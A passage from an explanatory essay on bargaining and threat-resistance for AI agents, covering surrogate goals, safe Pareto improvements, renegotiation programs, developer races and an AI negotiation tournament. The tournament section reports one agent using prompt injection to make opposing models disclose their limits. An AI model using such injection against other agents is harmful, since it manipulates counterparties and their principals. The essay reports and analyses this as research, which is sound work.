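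Even that refusal rate may be too high. If the responder loses 10,000 in a breakdown, its expected loss is about 185 for each unfair offer, although the offer was unfair by only 2 units. Over a hundred such offers, the chance of at least one breakdown is about 85 per cent. Because the safe refusal rate depends on what the proposer would lose, it does not fall when the responder has more to lose. The responder's expected loss is therefore small when a breakdown hurts both sides about equally and very large when nearly all the harm falls on the responder, as in extortion. In the earlier threat model, threats stopped being profitable only when the target refused at least 60 per cent of them, and it lost 1,000 each time it refused.

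If the policy deters unfair offers, an agent following it will rarely have to refuse one. The remaining breakdowns come from proposers who ignore incentives or sincerely hold a different view of fairness.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a way to handle sincere disagreement without a lottery. Two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 in total if they always cooperate and 8 if they always defect. One agent insists on defecting in a single round, which would give it 14 and the other 9. If the second agent accepted, everyone would learn to make the same demand. But suppose the first agent would also settle for 11, with 10 for the second. The second can accept this because both get less than the fair 12, so nobody gains by inventing a self-serving idea of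 fairness. Each agent can prepare a list of outcomes that get worse for both, such as 100 and 100, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98, and the two settle where their lists meet.

Under this scheme, both sides waste a little instead of risking a breakdown, which is a large advantage when a breakdown would be catastrophic. One commenter on the post suggested wasting even less by giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. If the first side thinks 12 each is fair, and the second thinks the first should get 11 and itself 13, the first would get 11 and the second 12. Other commenters objected that each agent's opinion would then affect only its opponent's payoff, so an agent could cut the other's share without reducing its own, and could threaten to do so.

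Every version needs a definition of a fair split, and a bad definition can itself reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses the CoCo value, which depends on a contest where each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Suppose two parties can freely transfer money, and one can destroy 1,000 of the other's at a cost of 5 to itself. The party that can destroy wins the contest by 995, and the CoCo value awards it half of that, about 498, just for not destroying anything. A definition that resists extortion has to ignore purely destructive abilities, which brings back the problem of telling a threat from an ordinary alternative. *Cooperative Oracles* avoids the need for a shared definition by giving each player its own "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

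The responder also has to know what the proposer is taking. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) shows that when the responder sees a claim only imperfectly, conflict occurs with some probability even if both sides know each other's preferences, and the risk rises as the responder's view gets noisier. In repeated dealings, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the proposer sees the same signal of what was claimed, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. AI agents that want to use probabilistic refusal would therefore do well to publish their rule in advance and keep a record that both sides can read.

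### Surrogate goals

A principal can change what happens after its agent refuses a threat, rather than how often the agent refuses. One way is to give the agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that is meant to draw threats away from what the principal cares about and that can be thwarted without harm. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposed adding a "meaningless" goal of this kind to an agent's values as a honeypot.

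Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob could have told his agent beforehand to object to Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it objects to $100 of negative advertising. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same costs and the same chance of driving Bob out of the market. But if the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

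In the earlier threat model, a target that yields half the time loses an average of 505 per threat, nearly all of it from refusals. If every threat is directed at a surrogate goal, the target loses only the average payment of 5. The threatener's expected profit is 1.5 in both cases, so a surrogate goal does not deter extortion, but it removes the harm that makes extortion catastrophic. Because the threatener is no worse off, it has less reason to resist a surrogate goal than a policy of never yielding, which is meant to make threats unprofitable.

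This works only if the threatener believes that the agent cares about the surrogate harm. Alice knows that Bob doesn't care whether she burns her own money, so she will suspect that he plans to overrule his agent. Bob may have to hand the decision over to the agent completely and let her verify that he has done so.

The surrogate must also be at least as useful to threaten as the original. If the agent minds both equally, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate, so that a threat to burn $99 works as well as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. Bob could instead have the agent yield less often to ordinary threats, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this would also change how it responds to threateners who have never heard of surrogate goals or ignore them, with no benefit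 in those cases.

Finally, the surrogate should not improve the threatener's bargaining position, a condition Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. An agent that gave in more readily to threats of money-burning than to threats of real harm would attract more threats. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) notes that it is hard to meet this condition and still draw threats to the surrogate, because the target may not know how much each threat would hurt the threatener through lost reputation or the reactions of third parties.

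Suppose that burning money costs any threatener 5, while carrying out the real threat costs 4 for a threatener with no reputation to protect and 12 for one with a reputation. The target yields half the time, and the gain is still 10 and the set-up cost 1. The threatener with no reputation expects a profit of 2 from the real threat and 1.5 from the surrogate, so it ignores the surrogate. The reputable threatener would expect to lose 2 by making the real threat, but expects to gain 1.5 by threatening the surrogate. The surrogate goal therefore fails to deflect the first threatener and gives the second a reason to make a threat it would not otherwise have made. A surrogate that costs only 3 to carry out would deflect the first threatener, but would make threats even more attractive to the second.

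Accepting the extra threats could be worthwhile, because the target loses 5 on average from each one and saves 500 from each threat it deflects. The objection is more serious when the demands are large, or when a stream of harmless threats would gradually take everything the target owns.

Spite creates a different problem, because a spiteful threatener values the real harm and has no use for a harmless substitute. The order of decisions also matters, because if Bob sets his agent's demands after he knows that threats will target the surrogate goal instead of anything he values, he has a reason to bargain recklessly, and Alice has a reason to reject the scheme. The Center therefore thinks the agent may need to acquire the surrogate goal before it chooses its demands, so that it has something to lose when it chooses them.

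### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a surrogate threat exactly as it would treat an ordinary one. They had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent business directory threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn an equal amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

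The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another used three separate conversations. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into the equivalent ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation in a conversation that never mentioned surrogate goals. The researchers also tried training a model for the translation step. In the remaining method, they trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.

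This last method matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse with every model. The three-step method had the smallest side effects, however. The researchers tested for these with 1,216 further scenarios in which someone might burn money for reasons unrelated to a threat, because an agent with a surrogate goal could start wasting resources on, say, opposing an art installation that burns banknotes. The three-step method shifted the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with a little over 5 for the simple prompt when models reasoned before answering, about 9 for the trained model, and more than 10 for the simple prompt without reasoning. Overall, the results favour the three-step method.

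The three-step method works partly because the model makes its decision in a conversation that contains no sign that the threat is harmless. A model that knew the threat was harmless might refuse more often, and the surrogate would then lose its appeal to threateners. But this design also implements the agent's concern for burning money in surrounding software that its owner could remove. A threatener would have to trust the owner to leave that software in place, and the experiment did not include a threatener that had to make this judgement.

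The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also far behind those of late 2026. GPT-3.5 declined to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for the three-step method. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to write instructions to correct both habits before testing.

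The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real target could answer negative advertisements with a positive campaign, but there is no obvious equivalent when someone burns money. An ordinary threat may also involve a third party whom the surrogate doesn't affect. In such cases it isn't clear what "the same response" would be, so developers would not know what to train.

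### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of the safe Pareto improvements mentioned earlier. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define the idea for principals who leave a decision to representatives. Let G be the original game, and let Π(G) be whatever outcome the representatives would reach in it. The principals don't know Π(G) and may be unable to put probabilities on it. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every principal i,

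uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G))

with certainty, where uᵢ is the principal's real payoff.

Their main example, the Demand Game, concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with newly discovered oil. Each appoints a commission, which can send the army to claim the desert, give up the desert and use the army only to defend existing territory, send only the country's leader to claim the desert, or give up the desert and raise no army. A country without an army risks invasion, so raising one is better for each side whatever the other does. If both countries send armies to claim the desert, there is a devastating war.

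The two parliaments can do better without predicting what their commissions would decide. They forbid both commissions to raise an army, so each can only send its leader to claim the desert or stay out. They also instruct the commissions to treat a clash between the two leaders as being as bad as a war. Each instruction takes effect only if the other parliament issues the matching one. The commissions now face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands, but demands that would have led to war now lead to a disagreement between two leaders in the desert.

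The argument depends on the assumptions that representatives never choose an option when another is better against everything the opponent might do, and that they play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. The principals don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

This arrangement preserves each side's incentives by changing what the representatives value. Principals who play for themselves can't do that, so for them the bad outcome has to stay bad. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of chicken to show what such principals can still do. One driver can also concede, which gives the other driver 8 and the conceding driver nothing. No sensible driver would choose to concede, but the two can make use of the option. Before playing, they agree to write "dare" or "swerve"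 on slips of paper and to let the slips determine what they actually do and who pays whom.

| What the slips say | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers should write down what they would otherwise have done. For instance, if only the first driver dares, the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8 units. If both dare, a lottery determines whether they crash or both swerve. They must crash in 5 cases out of 12 to average −2 each, so the agreement makes conflict less destructive but doesn't eliminate it.

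An outsider can help eliminate the crash. In ordinary chicken with the same four payoffs, the drivers could agree never to crash. If both slips read "dare", they instead pay a total of 24 to someone who bought the right to that money beforehand, and each ends up at −9, the same as in a crash. If each driver dares one time in six, a buyer should be willing to pay up to two-thirds of a unit for this right. The drivers share the price, and if the buyer pays the full two-thirds, their combined expected payoff rises from about 5.3 to 6, the highest total available.

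This could work well for server capacity. It is less useful against the losses that motivate the argument for accommodation, because no payment is equivalent to the death of everyone involved. The scheme also assumes that the drivers can pay whatever the agreement requires and that the buyer cannot influence what they write.

Many disputes have no safe Pareto improvement. The ordinary game of chicken has none under most earlier versions of the theory, because it lacks a useless option that the players could turn to their advantage. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and found that allowing payments made improvements considerably more common. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, since they could argue over how to share the gains, and so they can face the original bargaining problem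 again when choosing an improvement.

All of this requires binding agreements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a less demanding kind, in which others can detect a broken promise by watching how the game is played. This helps only if someone can still punish the breach, which may be impossible after a successful first strike. The Center's agenda also describes a gap that Oesterheld himself identified in the theory. Showing that a new arrangement beats the default does not mean that a principal should choose it over every other strategy. For example, Aliceland might prefer to commit to taking the desert.

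### Renegotiation after failed talks

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether self-interested agents would choose such an arrangement. The agents have possibly wrong beliefs about one another, and each submits a program that can read the other's code.

In the Scheduling Game, two AI assistants try to agree on one of three meeting times. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. This can happen when each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

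A renegotiation program first works out what the two original strategies would do. If they would fail to agree, it compares the improvements that the two sides are willing to accept, and adopts one if they match. Otherwise it plays the original strategy. Here the assistants could still demand their favourite slots but fall back on the third slot if neither gives way, so each principal gets 1 instead of nothing.

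The two sides might disagree about which fallback to use. To reduce this risk, each program announces a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program, and a rule picks an outcome from the fallbacks that appear in both sets. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff they get in any outcome that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. In the Scheduling Game, each player's minimum is 1.

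In effect, failed talks leave nobody worse off than if they had conceded completely, a guarantee that would be valuable against a doomsday device. In the earlier example, where A demands half the influence over a successor's values and B demands 80 per cent, both could agree that if talks fail they will compete for control without B's device. But in a contest over the whole future, the worst efficient outcome for A may be to lose everything, and the theorem guarantees A nothing better. The researchers show that players may do no better than this minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

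The proof relies on beliefs that a real agent might not hold. Each player must be certain that others will not treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. Each must also be certain that its rival will not respond to added fallbacks by withdrawing outcomes the player prefers, as long as those fallbacks give the rival no more than the guaranteed minimum or what the rival would have got anyway, whichever is greater. The model also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, read each other's code exactly and submit their programs independently.

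The Center's 2026 agenda questions several of these assumptions. An agent might worry that examining a rival's program closely would make the agent itself exploitable, and so respond only to a crude signal, such as whether the rival renegotiates at all. The agent might then bargain harder against every rival that does. The agenda also reports a flaw in the published algorithm, which offers its fallback even to rivals that become more aggressive. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but the Center has not yet confirmed that the formal argument still works.

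The flaw matters because making conflict less harmful can encourage systems to risk it. In the earlier example, two systems could each commit to demanding 60 per cent of a prize. When each commits 20 per cent of the time and a clash leaves both with nothing, they average 48 per cent each. If a clash instead leads to a fallback that gives each system 40 per cent, as much as it gets by giving way, committing never does worse than waiting and sometimes does better. Both systems then always commit and always end up with 40 per cent, less than they averaged when a clash left them with nothing.

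To prevent this, agents have to make the same demands they would have made without the fallback, and convince each other that they are doing so. The Center distinguishes two versions of this condition. The first requires an agent's demands to be the same whether or not its rival takes part. The stricter version also requires that the agent would have made the same demands if it had known beforehand that the rival would not take part. An agent that demands 60 per cent from everyone could meet the first version but fail the stricter one, because it would have demanded only 50 per cent without the prospect of a safe fallback. Researchers have not settled which version rivals would insist on.

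### Conditional disclosure

Sharing private information can keep talks from failing, whereas renegotiation limits the damage after they fail. In the cluster dispute, full disclosure would end the fights, but A would get the whole benefit. It would demand 0.6 from a robust B and 0.9 from a fragile one, leaving either type of B with exactly what it could expect from a fight. B therefore has little reason to disclose, especially if proving how robust it is would also show A where to attack.

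B's agent could reveal whether B is robust or fragile only to a program that has already committed to using the information in a certain way. Suppose A's agent commits to demand 0.55 from a robust B and 0.85 from a fragile one, and never to use what it learns in an attack. Both sides then gain because they avoid a fight. If the two kinds of B are equally likely, A's average payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.70, while a robust B gets 0.45 instead of 0.40 and a fragile one gets 0.15 instead of 0.10.

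As described earlier, Clifton argues that agents with such powers always have an equilibrium without waste. His argument relies on this kind of exchange. In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton developed a framework for commitment games with conditional disclosure. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that this framework could extend their renegotiation result to agents that don't know each other's payoffs.

Agents may fail to find a good agreement even when one exists. A and B could still disagree over whether the demands should be 0.55 and 0.85 or some other pair. B must also be able to prove its condition and trust that A's commitment covers every later use of the information, because A will still know about a weakness unless the part of its system that learned about it is erased.

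### How much of the case for accommodation remains

Suppose that renegotiation works as intended, so that a failed negotiation is never worse for A than conceding everything. If a rival demands a tenth of what A holds, A loses at most ten times as much from conflict as from yielding. Suppose also that firmness always deters aggressors and provokes fearful rivals 2 per cent of the time. Under the earlier break-even rule, the ratio of these losses must then be at least about 6 to justify yielding when one rival in ten is an aggressor, and at least 50 when half are. A ratio of ten could therefore justify yielding in the first case but not in the second. If the rival demands everything, the ratio is at most 1, and yielding is never the better choice.

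There is still a case for small concessions to rivals that are mostly frightened. The risk of irreversible catastrophe would no longer justify large concessions, because refusing them would no longer be likely to cause one.

That conclusion applies only when both sides take part. An agent may face a rival whose code it cannot inspect, one that has already made an incompatible commitment, or one that wants to cause harm. Developers also cannot assume that capable systems will work out these arrangements without help. The Center reports that the models it has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material.

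An agent facing such a rival can rely only on measures it can take alone, mainly probabilistic refusal and a limit on what it will concede. These are adequate when a dispute can go wrong without causing lasting damage. They help least against a single threat of enormous, one-sided harm, where it is no easier to choose between risking ruin and rewarding such threats.

These methods still need one form of conflict aversion, a preference for the less destructive of two options that are equally good for the agent's principal. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an agent will renegotiate whenever doing so leaves its expected payoff unchanged, but an indifferent agent might not bother and a spiteful one would refuse. Developers could train a system to have this preference, and it would not have to concede anything to a threat.

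## The objection that restraint favours less scrupulous developers

A company loses nothing when its AI system picks the less destructive of two equally good options, so a developer could include that preference without putting off customers. A stronger disposition toward restraint would sometimes make the system accept less than it could have got. Critics therefore object that developers who left it out would gain an advantage over those who included it.

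The objection combines three claims: restrained systems do worse in individual disputes, customers and states notice this and choose aggressive systems instead, and power then passes to the developers who care least about catastrophe. Each claim could be true while the next is false, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

### What a restrained system loses in a dispute

Suppose two systems dispute a prize worth 100, and each would win a fight half the time. One, the proposer, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other, the responder. A fight would cost the proposer 10 and the responder's company 10. A tough responder counts its company's cost as 10, but the developer of a soft responder has trained it to count that cost as 30. A tough responder therefore values a fight at 50 − 10 = 40 and accepts nothing less, while a soft one values it at 50 − 30 = 20 and accepts 20.

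As with the robust and fragile companies in the cluster dispute, the proposer cannot tell which kind it faces. If it offers 40, both kinds accept and it keeps 60. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the responder is soft and gets a fight worth 40 when the responder is tough. Where a share s of responders is soft, the lower offer is worth

80s + 40(1 − s) = 40 + 40s,

which is more than 60 once s exceeds one half.

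| Share of responders that are soft | Proposer's best offer | Chance of conflict | Payoff to a soft responder's company | Payoff to a tough responder's company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Just above 50% | 20 | Almost 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 75% | 20 | 25% | 20 | 40 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 | None left |

While fewer than half of the responders are soft, restraint makes no difference, because the proposer offers enough to satisfy everyone. Once more than half are soft, restraint causes fights, because the proposer bets on meeting a soft responder and makes a lower offer, which tough responders refuse. The tough responders' companies still end up with 40, while every soft system's company loses 20. The risk of a fight disappears only when every system is soft.

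A developer that adds restraint can therefore make conflict more likely if others do not follow. It also has a reason to remove the restraint, since its customer would then get 40 instead of 20. If developers can switch freely, the soft share should drift back to one half or below, where there is neither a penalty nor a benefit.

Milder restraint does less harm. If soft systems count a fight as costing 15 instead of 30, the proposer keeps offering 40 until 80 per cent of responders are soft, so the chance of conflict never exceeds 20 per cent. A soft system's company loses at most 5. Restraint in proposers also helps. A proposer that counts its own cost as 30 makes the low offer only when more than two-thirds of responders are soft. If the same systems both make and receive offers, the chance of conflict just past the halfway point is about 25 per cent instead of 50, because the soft half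 of proposers still offer 40. It jumps to about a third once the soft share passes two-thirds and soft proposers start making the low offer too.

This assumes that restraint is hidden. If the proposer can recognise a soft responder, it offers 20 to that one and 40 to a tough one. Nobody fights, but even the first company to adopt restraint gets 20 less. A widely used AI model is probably closer to this case, since a rival can run thousands of practice negotiations against it before the real one. So the claim that restrained systems lose disputes is right when rivals can see that a system will accept less and the contest is a one-off over a fixed prize, but many dealings between companies don't meet those conditions.

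### Why a company might want an aggressive agent

Schelling observed that people can gain by having someone with different interests negotiate for them. Economists call this strategic delegation, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applies it to how owners pay managers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner rewards managers for output beyond what it adds to profit.

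A small example shows why. Two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each makes 40 units and each firm earns 1,600. Now one owner has its manager act as if every unit brought in a bonus of 30. That manager makes 60 units, the rival's most profitable response is to cut back to 30, and the profits are 1,800 and 900. But the rival's owner can do the same. When each owner sets the bonus that earns its firm the most given the other's bonus, both settle on 24 per unit. Each firm then earns 1,152, less than the 1,600 it would have earned if both managers had maximised profit.

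Companies choosing AI negotiators could fall into the same trap. But Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell somewhat different goods and compete on price, owners want managers who are less eager to sell, because a manager who is slow to cut prices allows the rival to keep its own prices up. Suppose each firm sells 120 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Both earn 3,200 if their managers maximise profit. If one owner makes its manager a little reluctant to sell, its profit rises to about 3,214, and its rival's rises more, to about 3,315.

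An aggressive agent is thus worth having when rivals back down in the face of aggression, and a gentle one when they retaliate. The deterrence model and the spiral model disagree in a similar way about how rivals respond, and a company choosing an AI system may not know which kind of rival it faces.

Delegation also works only if rivals can see what kind of agent they face. *Recent Developments in Evolution* explains that opponents who cannot observe an agent's preferences behave the same way toward every agent. The best preferences are then those that lead an agent to act on its real interests, so hidden aggression brings no advantage.

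*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) suggests that visible preferences need not favour aggression. It models individuals who meet at random to play a two-person game. Their preferences determine how they act, but the real payoffs determine which preferences spread. A stable outcome has to be efficient when opponents can observe each other's preferences, but when they cannot, it has to be an equilibrium of the game, which may be inefficient. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the efficient outcome gives each player 3 points and the equilibrium gives each 1. When preferences are visible, newcomers who recognise one another can cooperate among themselves while treating everyone else as before, so they do better than a population in an inefficient outcome.

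The two results differ because a manager in a two-firm market never faces a copy of itself. AI agents often will if many companies use the same model, and a disposition that destroys value against its own copies is then a poor product. Customers may also avoid dealing with aggressive agents. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) adds partner choice to this kind of model and finds that neither selfish nor efficient preferences always prevail. Theory alone does not establish that customers will choose aggressive systems.

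### Who pays for restraint

A simpler reason to expect too little restraint is that the company deploying a restrained system bears the losses from its concessions, while the benefits of peace go mostly to others.

Suppose a company that shows restraint loses 2 units per dispute by accepting worse terms, but lowers by one percentage point the chance of a fight that would do 10 units of damage to the company, 10 to its rival and 980 to everyone else. The company gives up 2 units to reduce its own expected damage by 0.1. Its rival gains those 2 units, so restraint saves 10 units in expectation across everyone. The company would choose restraint out of self-interest only if it bore at least a fifth of the damage.

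This holds even if the company's managers are decent and well informed, and it also holds for a state whose system puts other countries at risk. One remedy is to make whoever deploys a system liable for harm to third parties. However, liability works poorly for the largest catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and there may be no working court to hear the case.

### Evidence from a negotiation competition

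The best available data on whether a gentler manner costs money comes from a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. The agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and each one faced every other, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, the agents haggled over the price of a chair. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

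The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and dominance (being assertive and competitive), then compared the scores with the results. They estimated that moving from the coldest instructions to the warmest raised the chance of a deal from about 55 to 73 per cent in the chair negotiation, and from about 57 to 73 per cent in the multi-issue one. The warmest agents there also earned about 260 more points than the coldest, on a base of about 1,200.

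Warm agents did get slightly worse terms. In the multi-issue negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmest agents earned about 60 points less than the coldest, out of roughly 1,800. Dominant agents earned about 40 points more when they reached a deal, but dominance made no clear difference to earnings when failed negotiations were included. Warmth also made no clear difference to earnings in the chair negotiation, where price was the only issue.

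So warmth helped when failing to agree left the parties worse off and they could create value together. The effects were modest, since warmth and dominance together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in results. Participants also wrote their own instructions, so the warm instructions may have been better in other respects.

An agent can also be warm without being restrained, since it can be sympathetic and still concede little. One set of instructions, which told the agent to behave like a therapist, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. At least one set called for ultimatums and threats, but every negotiation ended in a deal or no deal, so the worst an agent could do was walk away. The results are therefore much more relevant to ordinary commerce than to disputes that could become catastrophic.

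The agent that claimed the most value is better evidence for the critics. It used prompt injection, hidden commands that trick another model, to make opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. It then pressed them whenever they proposed anything worse than that. Its opponents rated dealing with it among the worst 4 per cent of experiences in the competition, which badly hurt its overall ranking because the organisers counted those ratings. A customer who cared only about money in a single deal might still have bought it. Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation services to large corporations.

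The overall winner focused on preparation and on guarding its plans. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, and it ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left. For a developer, this suggests that skill and protection against manipulation matter more to customers' results than aggression does. A system that lacks them will lose to an unscrupulous one whether or not it is restrained.

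### Races between developers

Even if customers are mostly indifferent, a small disadvantage could matter when developers are racing for a decisive lead. If the winner gained lasting control, falling behind would be a permanent loss, much like surrendering control in a dispute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

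A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows any team's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

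s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because differences in capability then matter more than cutting corners.

The researchers also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
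|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. In Fearon's account of war, by contrast, private information is a cause of conflict. The two findings are compatible, but they complicate any plan to make developers more transparent. A developer may reassure a rival by showing how its system bargains, but the rival may cut corners on safety if it learns how close the race is.

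In this model all teams dislike disaster equally, so it explains how competition wears down everyone's precautions, not how careless teams defeat careful ones. The critics' version is a race in which one of two teams takes no precautions, the other still cares about disaster, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. With μ = 1, the careful team does best to choose a safety level of one-third, compared with one-half against a team like itself at full enmity. It wins only 22 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 93 per cent. Disaster would be certain if it withdrew, so staying in the race does a little good, but only if the team lowers its own standards.

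These numbers support the critics only if precautions slow a team down as much as the model assumes. With μ = 10, the careful team takes full precautions and still wins about 40 per cent of the time. A bargaining disposition is a much smaller burden than safety precautions as a whole. If leaving it out improved a team's score by only 0.05 on the original scale, a team that included it would win about 45 per cent of races against an equally matched rival. Restraint mainly hurts a developer after deployment, through worse terms and perhaps lost customers. This would shift power to careless developers only if the lost revenue were large enough to slow the restrained developer's next round of development. The negotiation competition gives little reason to expect that, although it provides no evidence about military systems.

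A reader's comment in *AI arms race*, on the discussion site LessWrong, questions the trade-off between safety and effectiveness, arguing that developers may have to make a system safe in some respects for it to be effective in the real world. This is plausible for conflict, because an agent that starts avoidable disputes with its customers' suppliers is of little use, and customers would quickly notice. It is less plausible for rare catastrophes, because a system can appear to work well until one happens.

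Expecting a race can also help cause one. Each team in the model cuts safety because it expects the others to, and a developer who insists that rivals will never accept restraint gives them a reason to refuse it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects, none of which is a reason to go faster.

### Restraint that buys trust

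Restraint can be worthwhile if it persuades a rival to cooperate. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) concludes that two trustworthy parties can reassure each other by making sacrifices if trustworthy parties will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

Suppose lasting cooperation is worth 10 to a trustworthy agent, while an untrustworthy one plans to betray its partner once, for a gain of 5. Giving up 6 as a concession is then convincing, because the trustworthy agent still comes out 4 ahead and the untrustworthy one would lose by copying it. If a betrayal were worth 15, the untrustworthy agent would also gain from making any concession that left the trustworthy one ahead, so no concession could show which kind of agent was making it. Reassurance therefore works best in ordinary, repeated dealings. It is weakest where developers need it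 most, when a single betrayal could win control of something decisive.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. Whether AI systems can send such signals is a separate question. A concession by one copy of a model may be more informative than a concession by one person, because it may be strong evidence about the other copies. But the concession proves little if the developer updates the model the following week.

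### Restraint toward the restrained

A system could instead show restraint only toward rivals that are also restrained. In the bargaining example, it would put the harm from a fight at 30 when the proposer was also restrained, and at 10 otherwise. An unrestrained proposer that knew this would have to offer 40, as it does to a tough responder. Two restrained systems could agree to split the prize evenly. Its developer would lose nothing to competitors who left restraint out, and each new adopter would give the others one more safe partner. The same advantage lets cooperative newcomers spread when preferences are visible.

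The hard part of conditional restraint is recognising which other systems are restrained. If two restrained systems each recognise the other correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently, both are right in only 81 per cent of their meetings. In the rest, at least one treats the other as a threat. An unscrupulous developer also has a strong incentive to build a system that falsely appears restrained. Conditional restraint therefore needs some form of inspection, or at least a long record of behaviour that would have been hard to fake.

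Matching an unrestrained rival's conduct also gives up much of what advocates of accommodation wanted. A dispute between a restrained system and an unrestrained one is then just as dangerous as if nobody had trained for restraint. If the unrestrained system is acting from fear rather than greed, firmness may provoke it. A compromise is to match the rival only on price and shares, while always refusing to strike first and keeping talks open. These two habits limit escalation and give little advantage to a rival that wants better terms, though refusing to strike first can still be a serious disadvantage where the first strike decides the outcome.

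### Common standards

If every developer had to include the same disposition, none would gain by leaving it out. In the bargaining example, when all responders are soft, the proposer gets 80 and the responder 20. A company whose system proposes half the time averages 50, the same as when every system is tough and the split is 60 to 40. Universal restraint therefore removes the risk of a fight without lowering such a company's average share. It does favour companies whose systems usually make the offer, so a standard should restrain proposers as well.

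Companies still have an incentive to cheat. A company that secretly deploys a tough system among soft ones gets 80 when it proposes, and when it responds it fights and gets 40. It therefore averages 60 instead of 50. To remove that gain, the expected penalty must exceed 10 per dispute. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine must be above 100, which is more than the whole prize.

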